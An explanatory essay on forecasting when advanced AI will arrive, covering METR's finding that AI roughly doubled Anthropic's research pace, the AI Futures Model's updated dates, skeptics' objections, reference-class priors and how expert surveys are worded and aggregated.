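The important figure for the AI Futures Model is the part of the acceleration that AI caused, which Lifland and colleagues estimated at 1.7x in their November 10 update.

Speed-ups multiply, so if AI multiplies the pace by *a* and everything else multiplies it by *b*, then *a* × *b* = 2. Giving AI 80% of the effect on a logarithmic scale means

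*a* = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and leaves 1.15 for everything else. That matches the published 1.7, but so does another calculation. Someone who starts from the 1.9x benchmark estimate and credits AI with 80% of the extra speed gets 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in METR's two estimates, as the multiplicative version shows.

| Total acceleration | AI's share | Acceleration due to AI |
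|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.41 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.31 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 |

An acceleration of 1.7x would put Anthropic five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. It also surprised the people who had built the model. In August, Kokotajlo's parameters gave earlier dates than the other two authors' did, yet fewer than 4% of the simulated runs using those parameters had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

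### The November forecasts

All the forecasters in the update now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's report was their largest single source of evidence, but they also used several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their model.

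| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

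The research taste method gives September or July, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. It assumes AI progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, so it shows how much of the change in the forecast comes from the faster pace alone.

The method based on the Epoch index starts from the observation that each point now seems to add more uplift than the one before. If employees' reports of their own uplift are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI hardly helped a year ago, uplift has grown more steeply and the method gives July. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, which implies SAR in 2027, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

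Anthropic publishes a chart showing what share of its research tasks AI does at each level of independence. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from the chart and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but they are less independent than the number of methods suggests, because nearly all rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

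### What filtering does

The forecasters got February 2027 by keeping the old model and its parameter distributions but discarding every run that didn't match METR's observation. This is a way of applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose that AI's research taste improves quickly in 1,000 of 10,000 runs and slowly in the other 9,000. If 300 of the fast runs and 90 of the slow ones match the observation, 390 runs remain, or 3.9% of the total. Fast runs rise from 10% of the original set to 77% of the remaining runs, so the forecast now comes mostly from them, even though nobody has changed a parameter by hand.

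In the real model, the runs that passed the filter usually had AI with a high level of research taste already. In the median case, the AI's taste matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. The filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight-line method partly for this reason and partly because it lets further automation speed up progress. When the forecasters added a second condition, that AI's contribution had been 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later because the runs that met both conditions were growing more slowly.

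Filtering is less reliable when the observation is this surprising. The parameter values that remain come from the edge of the original distributions, where the forecasters had little reason to choose probabilities carefully. And if an equation in the model is wrong, filtering keeps the values that best compensate for the error, which hides it.

METR's finding could also be wrong. Suppose METR would be ten times as likely to report what it did if the true figure were at least 1.7x than if it were lower. Someone who started with the model's 4% probability of at least 1.7x should then raise it to about 29%, and would still think the true figure was probably lower. The filtered model skips this step because it treats 1.7x as a fact. The forecasters instead concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable because the 4% came from their own guesses. They looked for the mistake but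 reached no firm conclusion, so the November forecasts rest more on METR's finding than on a model that explains it.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than a 2x uplift for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Progress in effective compute comes from software and training computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training computation keeps contributing one, software has to contribute three for the total to double from two to four. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

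Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experimental compute follows its usual trend, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes a labor uplift of 4x to 9x. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift for the present is 10x.

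This is a demanding figure. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a 4x uplift of this kind would mean that Anthropic found using AI as valuable as having employees who worked without AI but did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Having four times as many employees would be less valuable, because a large team wastes effort on coordination.

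Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 12x in October 2026, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But they were answering informal Slack polls by choosing an emoji, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Other measures are much lower, though they compare different things.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Work with and without the latest internal models | About 12x |
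| METR survey, May 2026 | Value of work with and without AI | 1.4–2x |
| Code merged at Anthropic, spring 2026 | Output per person against 2021–2024 | 8x as much code, implying more than 2x uplift |
| METR trial, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 against Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8x |
| OpenAI survey | Frontier AI against GPT-5.2 | About 1.3x, by Tadepalli's calculation |

Respondents to METR's May survey (METR, 2026) reported a threefold gain in speed but a smaller gain in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the gain in value of any group, possibly because they remembered METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026) inferred the uplift of more than 2x from the volume of code, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

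The trial is the only entry in the table that measures performance directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That 1.8x speedup is a large gain over a model released in the same year, and it comes on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already added. But this was a pilot on one well-defined task, the kind of work AI does best.

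### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR, then changed position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argues that forecasters have reacted too strongly.

One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have raised overall progress by 1.24x, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Tadepalli thinks above-trend growth is very likely, because a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the follow-up published on November 28, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting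 for this extra compute. By the multiplicative calculation above, AI would then account for less than 1.41x.

AI arguably still caused the acceleration indirectly, since Anthropic bought the extra chips because of AI, but that history doesn't help the forecast much. A loop that needs more chips in every cycle will slow down sooner than one that only needs copies of a better model, because copying a model costs little, whereas chips cost money and take time to build.

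Davidson (2026) offers a stronger reply in *Updates from METR report*, arguing that if extra labor has already doubled the pace, then the strongest claims about shortages of computing power, made by some economists, are false. Davidson's forecast shifted much more toward early automation of AI research than toward a runaway acceleration afterwards, because such shortages could still appear later. The argument assumes that labor caused the doubling, which Tadepalli disputes. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on knowing how much Anthropic spent on experiments, which the company has not published.

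Tadepalli's second target is the uplift that the polls imply. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

A sevenfold labor uplift, which Tadepalli had earlier used to explain METR's result, multiplies progress by about 2.9, and losing 91% of R&D compute would divide progress by about the same amount. So if the uplift were 7x, Anthropic should be willing to give up 91% of its experimental compute, or 98% of its researchers, to keep its AI. Tadepalli doubts Anthropic's staff would agree.

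OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. Their median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the equation, those answers imply a labor uplift of about 1.3x and an overall acceleration of only 1.10x to 1.12x. Tadepalli expects the true figures to be higher, but not by much.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 excludes everything AI was already contributing when that model appeared in December 2025, but that is nearly the right baseline for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025. Stronger objections are that OpenAI and Anthropic are different companies, and that people are not obviously better at imagining the loss of a third of their chips than at estimating their own speed. The survey is good evidence that 12x is too high but weaker evidence for 1.3x, particularly given the 1.8x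 that METR measured between two Claude models.

Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence for Tadepalli. Its new Gemini models have caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic, though its own figures on automated research are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI uplift already determined which company leads, a company with less uplift should have fallen behind. Tadepalli accepts that Google may still trail in unreleased models.

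These objections weaken some of the November dates more than others. The filtered model's February 2027 date depends on AI being the main cause of the acceleration. The straight-line forecast for later in 2027 requires only that the recent pace continue, whatever its cause. That pace may not continue if it depends on an unusual surge in computing power.

The 35–65% range for TED-AI is the most open to challenge, for another reason that Tadepalli raises. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same research, but many people with long timelines expect that step to require data and experience from outside AI companies. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings give these people a reason to expect SAR sooner, but not to expect TED-AI soon after.

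### titotal's critique of the earlier model

In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, examined the models behind *AI 2027* in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve for time horizons, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and showed that the starting point hardly affects when such a curve reaches any high threshold.

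The table illustrates the problem by showing how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month if the first doubling took 4.5 months.

| Starting horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would be 3,600 times further from the goal than one that could manage one-hour tasks, yet on the superexponential curve it would arrive just 15 months later. In a model like that, the forecast date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measured horizon. titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that the model gave it a large share of the probability without varying how sharply it bent.

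Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, and the AI Futures Model replaced the models that titotal had criticized. The new model treats the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next as an uncertain parameter. That parameter matters less now that the authors prefer uplift to time horizons. But a model with many guessed parameters can still look more rigorous than the guesses justify. The under-4% result came from such a model, which gave too little probability to something its authors now believe has happened.

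### Company leaders who give dates without a model

The heads of AI companies mostly describe the same path without publishing any calculation. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given some of the earliest dates. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, he wrote that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. He was describing something close to TED-AI. The dates give a rough probability distribution, with very little probability after 2030. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was less definite about the latest date, writing that such AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further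 off.

In September 2026, according to Brinsa, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, mainly because their models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress once the rate reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met this threshold. It based that judgment on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models.

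Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given targets rather than probabilities. In October 2025 he announced goals of an automated research intern by September 2026, which OpenAI says it reached, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The later date is a few months after the period when the AI Futures forecasters expect SAR, though OpenAI's milestone is defined more loosely.

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal data that outside forecasters don't. They also have a reason to favor early dates, because they raise money from investors and recruit staff who want to work on something important. METR's assessment let people without that incentive see some of the same data, and it moved them toward the leaders' dates. Because of Anthropic's redactions, everyone else still has to choose between forecasts largely by deciding whom to trust.

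## Forecasts that rest on qualitative arguments

Many forecasters base their dates on a qualitative argument rather than a quantitative model. They argue, for example, that AI lacks an ability it will need or that businesses will be slow to use it, and then judge how many years that obstacle will last. Most of these forecasts give later dates than the AI Futures Project does, but some of the people most alarmed about AI also reason this way.

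### Missing abilities

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that AI couldn't replace most office workers because it didn't learn on the job. His essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) drew on more than 100 hours spent building AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, tasks at which he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what their audience liked, but a model lost whatever it had learned when the session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing the next student written notes on what went wrong.

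Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He had little basis for the later date except that seven years is a long time in AI, since the first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because companies could not keep quadrupling their training computation every year.

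Ryan Greenblatt replied that he thought the gap between human and AI learning was one of degree, because AI already learns from feedback but judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as well as people do. Kokotajlo replied with even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI sped up research, a discovery that seemed likely in 2032 would come much sooner.

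*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds a further argument. AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such skills for themselves, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. This is too simple, because a company might reasonably pay for skills it can sell now even if it expects a better method in two years.

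The ability was still missing a year later. Patel writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". Even so, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He no longer thinks his observation about learning rules out early dates.

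Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, gave a longer list of missing abilities in Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that AI agents weren't intelligent enough to do the work of an employee or intern, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. He expected fixing all this to take about ten years. When Patel asked why not one year or fifty, Karpathy cited some 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

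Karpathy also learned from a failed project at OpenAI, where he had worked on agents that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard, years before language models were good enough to support them. The agents pressed keys almost at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so they learned nothing. He thought that people who tried to build the whole system too early had missed a necessary step, which was to develop good enough language models first.

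Some items on Karpathy's list have advanced faster than a ten-year timeline would suggest. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically started working the previous December, and in September OpenAI announced its automated research intern. But OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so they were not yet the dependable colleague Karpathy had described.

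François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, has focused on how much AI can learn from few examples. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that the solver has to work out. Language models did badly for years, until OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% in December 2024. Chollet has since helped produce harder versions, including one made of small games without instructions. In August 2025 he said his estimate for AGI had shortened from ten years to five.

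Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and guessed that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. A year later, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, still listed the speed at which people master unfamiliar video games as a key difference between them and AI. The ARC results show that AI can succeed on a particular test of this ability, but not that it has caught up with people more generally.

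Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he had left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. These systems are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what an action will do. LeCun repeated his case in Seoul on October 12, 2026, arguing that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆* (凤凰网, 2026). In October 2024, he had estimated that human-level AI was several years to a decade away, with a long tail of later dates.

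The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute LeCun, who accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics because the sequences involved are predictable. His argument that they lack physical understanding applies directly to HLMI and FAOL, which include physical jobs. But given what he accepts about programming and mathematics, he would have to show that AI research also depends on physical understanding to justify a late date for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

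### Bottlenecks

Other forecasters worry more about the training signals available to AI than about its ability to learn. Much valuable work has no agreed measure of success that reinforcement learning could use as a reward. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat.

Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He also suggests testing whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Both tests would be hard to fake, but a company can run them only after training a model, so feedback is slow and expensive. Researchers also have to decide which ideas to try long before they have a finished model to test. METR failed to get useful new evaluations out of AI models, which supports Wu on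 this point.

Data is scarce in most fields outside software. AI companies got trillions of words from the internet for free, but nobody has recorded office work on anything like that scale. In 2025 Patel quoted the startup Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980.

Companies have since started buying the data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that makes training tasks for AI. To teach a model about cross-border leveraged buyouts, for example, a firm hires someone who does them, then builds a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and a way to grade the result. The shortage of data therefore looks more like an expense than a barrier. But if every specialty needs its own experts, progress will be uneven, and the last few occupations could take much longer than the first.

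In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize slow adoption. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the use of those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, and they give no date for AGI because they don't think reaching it would have sudden effects.

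The evidence on adoption is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers both how rapidly AI revenue has grown and how AI still struggles to run a business. Slow adoption is also a weak reason to expect a late date for a milestone defined by capability, because it delays capability only if AI has to learn from being used, as it might in a hospital or a courtroom.

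Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, bases his forecast on several bottlenecks. In 2025 his median for automating all remote work was about 2045. He argued that AI needed several more abilities as important as reasoning, and that earlier advances had come with enormous growth in computation that couldn't continue for much longer. As of November 27, 2026, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

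Erdil also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If AI managed both, the arguments from learning and from the physical world would be much weaker.

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam wrote a skeptic's account of self-improving AI, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). The host of the blog where it appeared credits him with predicting the rise of cheap solar power and batteries long before most people did, so he is unlikely to underestimate steep trends by habit. His comparison of test scores with success on real tasks is some of the best evidence that AI's gains shrink outside the laboratory.

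AI companies acknowledge some of the same limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already speeding up AI development but adds that full self-improvement "is not inevitable" and would require enough computing power. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is evidence against the view that bottlenecks would prevent any speed-up. It doesn't show how far the speed-up can go, especially if, as Tadepalli argues, extra chips caused much of it.

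### Refusing to give a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, thinks nobody can calculate when AGI will arrive. He also thinks superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that people shouldn't expect a clear signal that AGI is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew their own airplane. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible three years before he oversaw one. If even the inventors can be so wrong, other experts' feeling that AGI is far away is weak evidence of when it will come.

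Yudkowsky also described asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered. Within months, AI had made unexpected progress on one of the tasks they named, though it had not reached the level the panelist specified. He argued that people who confidently predict a long wait often can't say what AI will be unable to do in the meantime.

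In "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's forecast from biological anchors. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the number of operations a brain performs can't be used to estimate how many an AI will need, which depends on algorithms nobody has invented yet. He also cited a joke known as Platt's law, that forecasters always put AGI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the joke, with a median of about 2050, but Moravec's two forecasts, at 22 and 41 years, fit it less well.

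Cotra's forecast depended on judgment, and she did not treat any anchor as exact. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, her median moved to 2040 within two years, partly because she adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI. Yudkowsky declined to give a date of his own, saying only that he expected AGI sooner than she did. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he again treated the outcome as easier to predict than the year.

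Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, based on judgment alone, so qualitative arguments can support early dates as well as late ones. METR's report on Anthropic was close to a fire alarm for some people. Mowshowitz asks why they needed it to believe what AI companies had been telling them for months, and notes that many skeptics remain.

Yudkowsky is right that no calculation of AI timelines deserves much trust yet, but a government choosing between a two-year program and a twenty-year one still has to act on some view of timing, whether or not anyone states it.

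### Turning an argument into a curve

A forecaster who thinks AI still needs new discoveries can turn that belief into a timeline distribution by estimating how many it needs and how long each will take. Suppose AI needs three, each has to wait for the one before, and each takes five years on average. Suppose also that the next discovery is equally likely to come at any moment, however long people have been looking. The wait for each discovery then follows an exponential distribution, and the total wait follows a gamma distribution. The chance that all three have happened within *t* years is

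*F(t)* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/5) × (1 + *t*/5 + (*t*/5)²/2)

Counting from December 2026, the probability of arrival reaches 10% after about 5.5 years (2032), 50% after about 13 (2040) and 90% after about 27 (2053). Arrival in the next few years is very unlikely because it would take three lucky breaks in a row.

Now suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI needs no discovery, in which case it arrives within three years, with an equal chance in each year. The table compares the two forecasts.

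| Time from now | Three discoveries certainly needed | 30% chance that none is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2% | 32% |
| 5 years | 8% | 36% |
| 10 years | 32% | 53% |
| 15 years | 58% | 70% |
| 20 years | 76% | 83% |
| 30 years | 94% | 96% |

The new curve has two peaks. The chance of arrival is 10–11% in each of the first three years, drops below 2% in the fourth, and then climbs to nearly 4% around the tenth. The most likely year is now 2029, but the median is 2036, and the forecaster still thinks it more likely than not that AI needs three discoveries. Erdil's forecast may have a similar shape, with a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a median of 2040, though the two numbers are for different events.

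The example assumes that research keeps its present speed, an assumption Kokotajlo disputed in his reply to Patel. If AI made discoveries come three times as fast, each would take 20 months on average and the median would fall from 13 years to four and a half. Two people who agree about which abilities are missing could therefore give median forecasts nine years apart.

Forecasters have also tried counting insights. Epoch AI's review describes a model that starts with a guess about what fraction of the necessary discoveries people have already made, then extends the rate of major discoveries since 1945 in a straight line. The model gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2060 and a median date after 3000, because it puts a lot of weight on the possibility that most of the discoveries are still to come.

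### Forecasting with no path at all

A forecaster can also ignore how AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began. Each year, this person learns only how much effort people are putting into AI and whether they have built AGI.

Davidson treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a standard rule for such cases, but it starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial. It would have given the founders of AI a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the starting point. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

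1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance the forecaster gave to the first year. The number *v*, which Davidson called "virtual successes", reflects how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate. With a higher *v*, each failure lowers the estimate less.

Davidson's central estimate used *N* = 300 and *v* = 1. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364. The chance that every year from 2021 to 2036 would fail was

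363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The first-year chance matters most, and Davidson estimated it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way. The table shows the same rule applied to several of these classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
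| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, read optimistically | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society (upper limit) | 1/130 | 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Ambitious technologies, read conservatively | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Ambitious technologies, lowest defensible reading | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant reference class, but different readings of that class give results that differ by a factor of 24. His list of 11 scientific and technological achievements had a median completion time of 75 years, but it included only successes, so he had to guess how much to adjust for fields that failed. Reference classes can also go out of date. AI has begun to solve famous mathematical problems, so the historical rate at which conjectures were resolved may no longer hold.

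When each trial was a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, instead of a year, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%. When each trial was an increase in computation, it rose to 15%. The estimates rose because research work and computation were both growing fast. Davidson combined the versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Requiring several steps in sequence lowered the chances in the early decades but made little difference later, since the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

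Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the method leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. The omission now makes them too low. Six more years without AGI lower the chance for 2027 only to 1/370, and the chance for the decade to 2036 to 2.6%, regardless of what AI has learned to do since 2020.

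The method is still useful for answering the claim that AGI must be far off because people have been trying for so long. Seventy failures barely change an estimate that started at 1/300. Someone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 on these grounds would have had to believe in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Whether anyone can check these forecasts

Critics often complain that nothing counts as evidence against a date based on qualitative arguments. In the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), a reader asked what a language model would have to do within three years to make the author expect AGI much sooner. TsviBT replied that giving an answer "specific" enough to satisfy people seemed frustrating. Karpathy's ten-year forecast has the same problem. If half of his list is solved in two years,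 it isn't clear whether one, four or eight years remain.

People who distrust models reply that the same judgments are hidden in the models' parameters. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because a new AI model impressed him. Epoch AI's staff weighted the forecasting models in its review by how much they trusted them. One gave Cotra's biological anchors 0.76 and Davidson's priors 0.15, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. These weights remain subjective however many times the models are run, and they matter because Cotra's model has a median of 2052 and Davidson's has a median after 2100.

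The reply is fair, but explicit parameters have the advantage that critics can find them. *AI 2027* published the equations behind its models, so titotal could criticize them in detail. That kind of criticism isn't possible when a forecast rests only on a feeling about which decade advanced AI will arrive in.

Qualitative forecasters can get much of this advantage from a calculation as crude as the three-discovery example. If the first discovery comes after a year, the median remaining wait falls from 13 years to about eight. If five years pass without a discovery, the median remaining wait is still 13 years, so the expected date moves five years later. If three years pass without AGI, the forecaster has to give up the idea that AGI needed no discovery. Patel, Karpathy and LeCun could each say in advance which result would count as a discovery, so that readers would know how much their dates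 should move.

### Imprecise probabilities

Some critics object to single probabilities as well as single dates. A forecaster choosing a median might hesitate between 40 and 50 years and have no reason to prefer either. Picking 45 would suggest knowledge the forecaster doesn't have. The critics recommend keeping every value the evidence doesn't rule out and reporting the resulting range of forecasts. Peter Walley developed the mathematics for this approach in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

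An imprecise forecast consists of many probability curves, so it gives a range of probabilities for each year. This differs from a wide 80% interval, which comes from a single curve that assigns an exact probability to every year.

For example, suppose the forecaster who thinks three discoveries are missing can't say whether each takes three years on average or ten, and puts the chance that AI needs none of them between 10% and 50%. The probability that AI arrives within three years then ranges from 10% to 54%, and within ten years from 17% to 82%.

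Such ranges can still guide decisions. If a precaution against arrival within three years is worth taking at a probability of 4%, it is worth taking under all of these curves. But if it is worth taking only above 30%, it is justified under some curves and not others, and the official has to choose without the forecaster's help. Defenders of precise probabilities argue that the official's choice will imply a single number anyway, so the forecaster, who knows more, should supply it. For a decision like that, a best guess published with the range would be more useful than either alone.

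## How surveys combine many forecasts into one curve

A survey of forecasters starts with a probability curve for each person, but the published result is usually a single curve and a headline year. The best-known surveys of AI researchers are the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The headline results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Both years depend on how the researchers worded the questions, turned the answers into curves and averaged them, and other reasonable choices would have moved the dates by decades.

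### Two ways of asking

Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for that chance to reach fixed levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplied three points on a cumulative curve.

The answers differed widely depending on whether the survey supplied the year or the probability, although in principle this should make no difference. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in answer to either question. The table shows the median answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published.

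| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10% | 5 | 40 |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Years until the chance is 90% | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

When asked in what year high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing, the median respondent chose a date 20 years away. Other respondents were asked how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years, and their median answers were 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the 50% points for the two groups were 17 and 34 years away, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

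The effect also appears for nearer milestones. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among respondents who were instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% named 2043 or later.

Nobody has established the cause. One possibility is that people asked when the chance will reach 90% tend to assume it will do so within a familiar stretch of time, whereas doubters asked about three fixed years can give a low probability for each.

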